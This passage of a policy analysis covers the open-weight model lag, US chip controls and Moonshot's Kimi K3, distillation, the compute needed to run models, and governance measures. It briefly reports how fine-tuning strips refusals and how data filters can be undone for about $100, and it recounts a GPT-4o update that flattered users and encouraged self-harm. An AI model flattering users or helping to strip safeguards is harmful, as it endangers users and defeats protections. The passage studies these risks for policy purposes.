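All of these comparisons measure the lag from the date a hosted model becomes available or its developer announces it. The developer has usually had the model for some time by then. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They assume Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Fable to the public. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models.

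The lag can be much longer if we count from the end of training. Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026, and Ergo's score matched what Fable 5 had reached 175 days before. Adding the 114 days gives 289, or about nine and a half months. That overstates Amazon's disadvantage as a developer, because Amazon presumably also had Ergo before publishing it. But the longer count is the relevant one for the public, because it measures the time from when somebody first had the ability to when anyone could download it.

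The value of the extra months depends on whom the developer tells about a new ability. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders months before comparable weights were public, so they could work with the actual model. If a company keeps a new ability to itself, outsiders get no warning beyond the public release.

### The chips behind Kimi K3

Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so if US chip controls affect the lag, the effect should show up in these companies' models. The companies have less computing power to work with. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

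Differences in compute alone would suggest a much longer lag than anyone has measured. If training to a given level takes three to four times less compute every year, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute should reach that level about a year and a half to two years after the leader. This is only a rough guide, since national totals are a poor measure of a single company's compute, and companies use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments. But individual models also show a shorter lag than compute would suggest. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI used about eleven times as much for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5, which falls below the EU's training threshold, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0.

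Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, was 95 days behind by Raschka's measure. Within a week or so, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking export controls to build it. Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, quotes his claim that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese firms. Kratsios published no evidence, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

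Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Washington more about the remedy than about the facts. He called open models like Kimi "excellent" and argued that shutting China out only pushes it to build its own chips and software. Nvidia would profit from fewer restrictions, but Huang's argument has some evidence behind it, since Z.ai already has a data center that runs only on Chinese chips.

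The news site The Information, also citing unnamed sources, gave more detail on Moonshot's methods. According to Tom's Hardware, The Information reported that Moonshot used Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, at two Chinese firms. Neither firm had enough, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across data centers. Semafor also mentions capacity from several cloud providers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German report, cites The Information for the claim that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for K3.

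These accounts differ on where the chips were, although Moonshot could have used chips in several places over a long project. They agree that Moonshot relied on advanced Nvidia chips and got them by routes that the controls either prohibited or had left open. If so, the 95 days measure how far a Chinese developer falls behind under controls it can get around. The lag might be considerably longer under effective controls, because Moonshot probably would not have joined servers in separate buildings if it could have trained as good a model without those servers.

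The US licensing rule of November 2026 targets one of these routes, the use of overseas data centers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. KIberblick calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027.

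This forecast is anonymous and assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not achieve. Doubling the time between major releases also would not necessarily double the lag, because a developer can keep improving a model it already has. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than four months after K3, and it was only 64 days behind the frontier when it was released. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November, building on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three times that size or more.

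### Distillation and the decision to publish

Chinese developers have also used distillation to learn from the models they are trying to match. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This saves much of the expensive trial and error of finding out what good answers look like. The developer still needs chips to train a model able to learn from the answers, but it can do more with a limited supply.

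Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing US models to avoid detection. But by Raschka's count, Fable 5 became public in early June, about five weeks before K3 launched, and most of K3's training must have been over by then. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have influenced only the final stages.

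China's commerce ministry makes a similar argument in a statement translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It calls the accusations of distillation baseless and cites the very short interval between US and Chinese releases. That short interval is evidence against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable. But the final stages of training can add a great deal of ability, and Moonshot could have distilled older US models before Fable existed.

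The delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is better evidence that distillation matters. Z.ai had planned to release the model, which has roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. One of The Business Times' sources blames the delay partly on OpenAI's and Anthropic's increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The source expects the chip rule to delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on November 19, so it can hardly explain why the model wasn't ready that month. If the source is right, the two American companies lengthened the lag by protecting their own hosted models, without any new chip rule.

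The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was 71 days behind the frontier. In April 2026, it offered its Muse Spark model only as a hosted service. Epoch gave Muse Spark a score of 155.1, about what Claude Opus 4.6 had reached two months earlier. If Meta had published the weights, the best open-weight model that month would have been roughly two months behind the frontier, rather than five months behind, as Kimi K2.6 was. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the stronger ones, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own servers.

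Governments may also influence whether companies release model weights. In July, the Sinica Podcast discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting transfers of model weights abroad. If China imposed such limits, the open-weight models available to most of the world would fall further behind the frontier, and an observer in Washington could easily mistake this for an effect of chip controls.

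Plentiful chips evidently don't guarantee a short lag. Amazon faces no chip ban and runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, yet its Ergo model was 175 days behind the frontier when it came out, almost three times as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. Amazon may have started late, kept better models for itself or been less willing to learn from competitors' outputs. One model isn't enough evidence to tell which, and Moonshot might have been even closer to the frontier with Amazon's chips.

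### What a tighter control could add

Ergo also sets a rough upper limit on what controls aimed at China could have achieved by the end of 2026. On December 3, the best open-weight model overall was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one was 177 days behind. If no Chinese company had published any weights, the lag would have been up to 84 days longer. The difference would have been larger a few days earlier, before Ergo came out, and it will grow again if US developers stop publishing strong models. This estimate leaves out anything Amazon may have learned from Chinese models.

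Moonshot's forecast leads to a similar figure. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each is three months behind the frontier on arrival. The lag grows to nine months just before the next release and averages six. If the company releases a model once a year with the same lag on arrival, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine. Doubling the interval adds three months to the average lag and six to the maximum. The effect would be larger if the slower schedule also left each new model further behind on arrival. Upgrades such as K3.1 Pro and releases by other companies would make it smaller.

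Much tighter chip controls might therefore add about two to six months to the lag of three to ten months over the next year or two. That would give people substantially more time to repair software or stockpile vaccines, but it would be far from enough to keep an ability scarce permanently. The gain may also shrink as China makes more of its own chips. Semafor reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose by 2,850% in the first half of 2026, and that a state-backed company is reportedly preparing to mass-produce lithography machines.

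The release dates of GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be the first test of this estimate, but they won't be enough to separate the effects of the chip rule from those of the safeguards against distillation, because both are affecting the same companies at the same time. Estimates of training compute would help. If Moonshot trains K4 with little more compute than K3 and falls behind, the chip rule is a likely cause. If it gets the compute it wanted and still falls behind, the safeguards are the better explanation.

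Chinese hosted models would also be a useful comparison, since their developers face the same chip rules but have not published the weights. If those models keep up with the frontier while Chinese open-weight models fall behind, the cause is probably a decision about publishing. If American open-weight models fall behind by as much as Chinese ones, chip controls can't be the main reason. All of these comparisons need private tests and a consistent date from which to measure the lag, such as the day the weights are released, because an effect of two or three months is no larger than the current disagreement between public and private tests.

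## How much computing power it takes to run a released model

Whether chip controls can still limit the use of a published model depends on the model's size and how many copies someone wants to run. A hobbyist may need one graphics card, and a criminal group may need a few rented servers. A government that wants to use a large model nationwide may need hundreds of thousands of data-center chips.

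### From one graphics card to hundreds of thousands of chips

To answer at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of a model's weights in fast memory. Users often compress the weights to four bits per parameter, which slightly reduces accuracy. A billion parameters then take up half a gigabyte, so the 24-gigabyte graphics cards that people use to make deepfake add-ons can hold a language model of about 40 billion parameters, with some memory left for the text it is working on. A fraudster writing fake bank messages needs nothing larger, so only a control that covered gaming computers could hinder this use.

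The strongest open-weight models are much bigger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At four bits each, its weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so holding them would take 59 of those graphics cards. An enthusiast could keep most of the model in ordinary memory or on disks, but it would then answer very slowly.

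A group that wants to run K3 at full speed would rent data-center chips. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them would be just enough to hold the weights. Three standard servers have 24 chips and 1,920 gigabytes in total, which would leave about 520 gigabytes for the requests the model is handling. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the group would pay $72 an hour, though criminals using a stolen cloud account would pay nothing. One copy of the model can also serve many requests at once. If it can handle 50, the 24 chips could run 50 AI agents continuously.

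Ten thousand copies would take 240,000 H100s, about as many chips as the largest training clusters have. At this scale, a shortage of chips does limit what a government or company can do with a model it already has. scaling01 points out that the number and type of a country's chips determine how many copies it can run and how fast they work. CSIS similarly argued, in discussing the January 2025 diffusion framework, that China still had too little compute for deployment and for letting models reason longer.

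Some mass uses need far fewer chips, though, because a small model is good enough. Suppose a government wants to read 1,000 tokens a day, around 750 words, from each of a billion people, using a model with four billion parameters. Reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the job takes 8 × 10^21 operations a day. An H100 running at 35% of its top speed performs about 3 × 10^19 a day, so the government would need roughly 270 chips. A model that needed ten times as much calculation per token would take only 2,700. Chip controls therefore offer less protection against this kind of surveillance than the number of people affected might suggest.

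### Reaching installed chips through their operators

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export controls, decided in 2009 that they did not cover selling computing power over the internet and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19 narrows that exception. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments.

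Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to certain companies. Those companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

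Compute counts as significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones that share resources and balance work between them.

The license requirement also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Malaysian company imported 5,000 chips for local banks and then decides to let a Chinese AI developer use 2,000 of them. The company may now need a license, even though the chips haven't moved. A new owner who had no part in the original sale may need one too. Data centers that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

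The US government can reach chips already installed abroad by threatening the operator's next order, though it can't switch the chips off. The threat is serious for a cloud company that has to keep buying new chips to stay in business, but weaker for an operator content with the chips it has. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable, so some operators may fight the rule.

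*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that exporters now also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted. The rule exempts companies with US headquarters if they file monthly reports. It also exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new license rules of their own.

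Suppliers had begun pressuring operators before the rule came out. Nvidia set its overseas cloud partners a 51% non-Chinese quota for chip rentals, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Under a percentage quota, larger operators can rent more chips to Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 chips could still rent them thousands, which the government's fixed threshold would not allow without a license.

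The early reaction suggests that operators take the new rule seriously. In *No Red Flags*, written for SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) relay reports that data centers with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have put loans for related projects on hold. They also point to a large gap. Export law is poorly suited to chips that never leave the country, so Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

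### What fits under the threshold

A user below the threshold needs no license under this part of the rule, so the threshold's size matters more than its existence. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. This figure agrees with Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, which equates the old framework's quota of 790,000,000 TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or about 335 of the newer B200s.

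Those 760 chips have 60,800 gigabytes of memory, enough for 43 copies of K3 at 1,400 gigabytes each, but that leaves almost no memory for handling requests. If each copy gets three full servers, the number falls to 31. So 30 to 40 copies is a fair estimate at four bits per parameter, and about half as many would fit at eight bits. If each copy serves 50 agents, a customer could run 1,500 to 2,000 agents at four bits without reaching the threshold.

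For training, we also need to know how much of the chips' top speed a developer can use. Chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, and 40% is a reasonable assumption. Over 90 days, 760 H100s would then perform 2.3 × 10^24 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 4.7 × 10^24 if the developer managed to train entirely with 8-bit numbers. Both are below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

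The 760 chips would supply roughly 1.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At that rate, they could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about five months. That run took 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 that Nvidia had adapted for China.

The American threshold has a weakness as a limit on training. TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, whereas the EU counts the total operations in a training run. A developer that stays just below 12,000,000 TPP can train for as long as it likes, and would pass 10^25 FLOP after six months to a little over a year. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's would take about four to seven and a half months, but one the size of GPT-5's, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, would take three to seven years, by which time the model would be far out of date.

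| Use | Nvidia H100 chips | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K3 | 24 | 3% |
| Reading a billion people's messages with a small model | 270 | 36% |
| 30 to 40 copies of Kimi K3 | 760 | 100% |
| Training with GPT-5's estimated compute in 90 days | 10,000 to 21,000 | 14 to 27 times |
| 10,000 copies of Kimi K3 | 240,000 | About 320 times |

The rule therefore constrains frontier training and the mass use of large models, but hardly affects small-scale use. This fits its purpose. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage from the rule about keeping companies in countries of concern from using US chips "to train advanced SI models" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI). A gang that rents 24 chips is far below the threshold, and the remote-access control doesn't apply to it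 unless it is from an arms-embargoed country.

The 90 days may also matter for training. A Chinese developer that was already renting 20,000 H100s in November could perform between 6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 operations, enough for one more very large training run, before the provider had to get a license or cut off access.

After that, Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad, according to a SemiAnalysis prediction reported in *SemiAnalysis* (2026) on the news site AIAIAI.FYI. This would make technical sense because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, while copies of a finished model can work independently in different buildings. A company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and run about 290 copies of K3 on them. Whether the rule permits this may depend on how BIS interprets "linked", since the definition includes balancing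 work between sites.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer of a data center or to all of them combined. Wiley describes it as applying to the compute a data center provides to an entity, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural and suggests that operators consider separating these customers' chips from everyone else's. If the total counts, eight unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put their data center over the threshold. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and may change such details.

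### Getting more from a model without training a new one

The number of chips needed for a harmful task can change after a model's release, as people learn to get more out of the model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such improvements "non-model gains". Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, whose own safety tests face this problem because developers test a model before release and users later find ways to make it do more.

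Using more computing power to run a model can improve its results by letting it reason longer or make more attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only four billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary home computer. It performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it wrote many candidate solutions and repeatedly combined them into better ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

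Repeated attempts help most when it is easy to tell which one worked. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.98^*k*

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, 35 attempts give it a better than even chance of solving it at least once, and 228 give it a 99% chance. More attempts don't help if the model can't solve the problem at all. A hacker can often check quickly whether an attack on a program works, so a weak model with many tries may do as well as a strong one with a single try. Someone designing a pathogen can't cheaply test 228 designs, and would have to rely on the model to pick the best one.

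Systems gains come from what people build around a model, such as detailed instructions, access to other software, teams of agents, or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown flaw in real software. Outside groups have since built similar systems using models they didn't train. Building and testing such a system takes skill and some compute, but once the method is public, anyone can copy it.

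Asset gains come from combining a model with something that its developer and testers never had. Goemans and colleagues give the examples of classified weapons data, unpublished software flaws, unpublished data on pathogens and specialised military hardware. They cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Few people hold such assets, and many of them work for governments, so these gains are mainly a concern at the largest scale.

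Chip controls affect inference gains the most, because these need extra computing every time. If a group with 24 H100s wants K3 to make 100 attempts at each problem instead of one, it must wait up to 100 times as long or rent up to 2,400 chips, about three times the US threshold. The delay matters to an attacker who needs the answer within an hour, but a patient one could leave the machines running for a few weeks. Systems gains and asset gains mostly don't depend on extra chips, and better tools can even reduce the compute a task takes by helping the model avoid dead ends.

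One objection is that the underlying model still limits what these systems can achieve. Many of the most impressive, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that rules on models remain important, but reply that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability as widely available models improve, even if the very best results still require a frontier model. They add that complex systems may benefit more from a strong model than from a weak one. If so, each new open-weight release makes every existing tool more useful, and delaying the release would delay that gain as well as the gain from the model itself.

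### Governing what people build and where it runs

These gains also make safety tests harder to interpret, since nobody can try every tool or pay for every amount of reasoning. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. For example, a tester might give one team a home computer for a month and another 24 rented chips for a week. The results would be more useful than a single maximum score, but they would need updating whenever someone published a better method. Developers can watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for such methods and retest their models when new ones appear.

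The group proposes adding four kinds of governance to rules on models, each aimed at a different party.

System governance applies to companies that build products on top of models. Most, such as the makers of a language-learning app, add nothing dangerous and would need no new duties. But if a company's coding assistant is much better at finding software flaws than the model it is built on, the company should test the assistant and add its own safeguards. Finding the few such products among thousands would be difficult.

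Entity governance applies to organisations as a whole. A regulator could require internal channels for reporting risks, safety committees, or registration before a company may offer powerful systems. A developer might then have to review a model again before letting it reason for ten times as long. Such rules can become a formality and favour established companies. They also don't work well for open-weight models, where there may be no single organisation in charge.

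Agent governance limits what AI agents may do and makes them traceable. Agents could carry identifiers, follow shared rules for dealing with one another, and have access only to certain accounts or files. A criminal running a private copy would ignore these measures, but banks and websites could still reject agents without a valid identifier, as email providers already reject mail from suspicious senders. An agent posing as a person might get through.

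Cloud governance is the closest of the four to chip controls, because it works through the companies that own the chips. It is also the most promising for our group with 24 rented H100s. Goemans and colleagues describe three methods a cloud company could use: checking its customers' identities, scanning some activity for signs of misuse such as pathogen development, and looking for unusual patterns of compute use. They think the methods would work best together. For example, if an automatic scan raised an alarm while a customer's compute use jumped, the company might have good reason to inspect a few specific records, unless the customer was verified and had a legitimate explanation.

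Scanning is much easier when the cloud company runs the model itself than when customers run their own models on bare machines they rent. To scan those machines, the company would need technology that checks a computation without exposing the customer's data, and that technology may not be good enough yet. Patterns of use may not reveal much, because 24 chips searching for software flaws look a lot like 24 chips doing any other long task. A security company might also be running the same search to protect its clients.

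Identity checks would be cheaper but also have gaps. Ansari points out that they suit training better, because a few large, easily identified customers rent the training clusters for long periods. Customers who only run models send huge numbers of small requests, many written by other software. Monitoring those requests also intrudes much more on users' privacy than asking who is paying for a training run.

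Governments can make some of these checks a condition of supplying chips. An American chip rule from January 2026 already does so for exporters whose customers sell AI as a service, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The exporter must verify commitments to disclose any transfer of model weights and to deny prohibited parties remote access to what the customer trains on the chips. Such a condition binds the operator when it most wants something from the government, but it protects only models whose weights are still private.

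### Controls that depend on a cooperative operator

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing inference by how ready they are, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Each mechanism monitors what a model does, verifies what an operator claims, or enforces limits. One of the verification mechanisms relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Fifteen of the 20 have commercial foundations, meaning a major provider already uses the underlying technology.

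The top rating shows that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it against someone trying to defeat it. The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. A second person who independently rated seven of the mechanisms agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

Ansari examines who could defeat the mechanisms, considering adversaries with three levels of capability in four roles: developing a model, operating it, using it, and modifying it or building tools around it. A user might spread a suspicious job over many fake accounts. An operator might lie about which model it is running. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its built-in limits, although controls on the platform that hosts it can survive. The mechanisms work only when the operator cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None is adequate against a highly capable state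 that runs the model itself.

The ratings also cover only major commercial providers. Neither they nor the November chip rule covers a home user with a downloaded model. The criminal group on rented chips is the best target for inference governance, if its cloud company is willing to check its customers. If one company refuses such customers, they can move to another with lower standards, so most of the market would have to run these checks.

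Restricting the supply of chips remains the main way outsiders can limit a state that won't cooperate, but that supply is already large. Nanos and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China despite the controls. They rely partly on trade figures, in which the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records exporting to China. Such figures never match exactly, because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it first ships them, but the gap would also be consistent with chips passing through other countries. Amazon's 2023 cluster needed about 1.25 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million chips, enough to run 50,000 copies of Kimi K3. China also needs those chips to train new models and serve ordinary customers, so tighter controls could still force its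 government and companies to choose between these uses.

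## What can still be changed or withdrawn after a model is released

If Moonshot discovered a dangerous fault in Kimi K3, it could correct the version on its own servers, and customers would get the corrected model with their next request. Copies on other people's chips would keep the fault until whoever ran them chose to replace them. Restricting chips can limit how many of those copies run, but it doesn't change what each copy can do.

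### Taking back a hosted model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Users didn't have to install anything, and nobody could keep the faulty model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI has published. People download it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If the same fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could only have published a better version and asked people to switch.

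A host can also act against only some users, as Anthropic did when it shut down projects for monitoring dissidents. But it has to notice the problem first. GPT-4o's flattery was easy to see in ordinary conversations, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its model's break-ins. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it, since malware keeps working after the model that wrote it is gone. A company also has a commercial reason to hesitate before withdrawing a model that customers have built products on.

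Some hosts let customers fine-tune a closed model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research in which such fine-tuning broke a hosted model's safeguards, and argues that restricting open weights therefore misses the main weakness. This seems only partly right, because a host can inspect customers' training data or stop offering the service, and nobody can do either for a model on a private computer.

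### Copies that outlast the original

Users had saved many models of real people before Civitai banned them, and soon reposted thousands on Hugging Face. Casper and colleagues note that sites like Hugging Face struggle to find and remove models that break their rules, partly because there are so many. Gomes puts the number of public models on Hugging Face in 2025 at over two million.

Better tracing might help sites find models related to ones they have banned. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights alone which model it was adapted from. Developers can also put an identifying mark in the weights, though it is hard to make one that is both unnoticeable and difficult to remove. Neither method helps with a copy that never leaves its owner's computer.

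Licences are an even weaker control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

K3's size offers some protection, because running it at full speed takes several servers. Most businesses that use it therefore depend on a cloud company to host it, and would lose convenient access if the large cloud companies dropped it. A government or a well-funded criminal group with its own copy and chips would still be able to run it. Removing a model from public sites is therefore most useful against casual misuse, such as making deepfakes of classmates, and least useful against the people governments worry about most.

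### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can't change copies of a model that others have downloaded, so any protection has to be in the weights from the start. If a separate program screens requests, users can leave it out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests changes the weights, but further training can remove the refusals, and people have published thousands of text models modified this way. A more promising approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

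According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, but kept general coding. It then used an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws to compare the model with a similar version trained with that material.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. K3, released three months earlier, had solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who can make many attempts at each target might hardly notice the difference.

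Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the cuts made a difference, because they lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash to below it. V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test by Moonshot's count.

Two things probably limited what the cuts achieved. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the stage after pretraining, so the model presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining. Second, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one.

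### Filtering biology from the start

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) intervened earlier, in the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed text about biology that somebody could misuse. They measured the effect with questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge.

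Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, such as "pathogen". These made up about 8% of the pretraining text. The strict version removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and the researchers kept those it classified as harmless. As a result, they removed 5% of that phase's documents instead of 9.4%.

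Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, or about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100s, which would cost less than $9,000 at $3 per chip-hour. On a multiple-choice test where guessing would get a quarter of the questions right, the unfiltered model got half right and the filtered models scored low. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did.

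This is a big improvement, but the older safeguards were weak. Three hundred million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, which would rule out many novices. But one skilled person could do the work and post the result for everyone else, as people already do with other modified models.

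Maiwald and colleagues tested the same idea on models trained on protein sequences, which biologists use to design new molecules. They trained models with and without viral proteins in the data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As size increased, the filtered models improved only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). On other proteins, they improved 99% as much. Filtering therefore mainly affected viral proteins, and it worked better in bigger models. But the loss varied greatly across virus families, and further training on the missing proteins restored the ability for about $80, even in the largest model.

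Developers usually publish the weights of biological models, which tend to be too small for training thresholds to cover, as AlphaFold is. Some developers voluntarily filter their training data. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed material during pretraining rather than only leaving it out, using medical knowledge as the test case. To bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the *Deep Ignorance* models, undoing the protection would cost up to about $2,000 instead of $100.

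Both newer studies give some reason to expect better results in larger models. If the cost of undoing a filter rose in proportion to a model's size, it would be roughly $20,000 to $40,000 for a model as big as K3. This figure is a guess, since it is far outside the range anyone has tested, and it may be too high because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. That cost would deter hobbyists, but not a state or a rich criminal group.

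### Problems that remain unsolved

A model can also use information that it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about the missing biology when given a text containing the answer, such as one a model might find through web search. Another technique helped against this, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who both supplied such a text and trained the model further.

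It is unclear how much this weakens filtering. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, so a model that knows nothing about virology may be bad at searching for virology answers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models. That seems a serious gap, given how many models now search the web.

Researchers don't know whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text that a filter let through, or how much harder filtering becomes across many languages. Results so far suggest that filtering works best on whole fields of science and less well on narrow topics or tendencies such as rudeness or agreeing to harmful requests. OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss seems to have had little effect, but developers publish so little about their methods that outsiders can't easily tell why.

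Testing is behind as well. Developers who plan to publish a model's weights should test what it can do after being tampered with, because people will tamper with it. Casper and colleagues could name only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for misuse as a test before release.

They see more promise in releasing models in stages. A developer can offer a model as a hosted service first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. During those 12 days it could still have cancelled the open release. That is very little time for outsiders to test a new model. A rule requiring three months would give them more time, but it would also lengthen the open-weight lag by almost three months.

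Instead of fully releasing a model, a developer could keep part of it on its own servers, tie it to particular chips, or encrypt it so that it works only with the developer's help. Keeping part of the model on a server makes it slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Tying it to particular chips would require secure hardware that few users have. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but K3 has tens of thousands of times more.

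### What European law can reach

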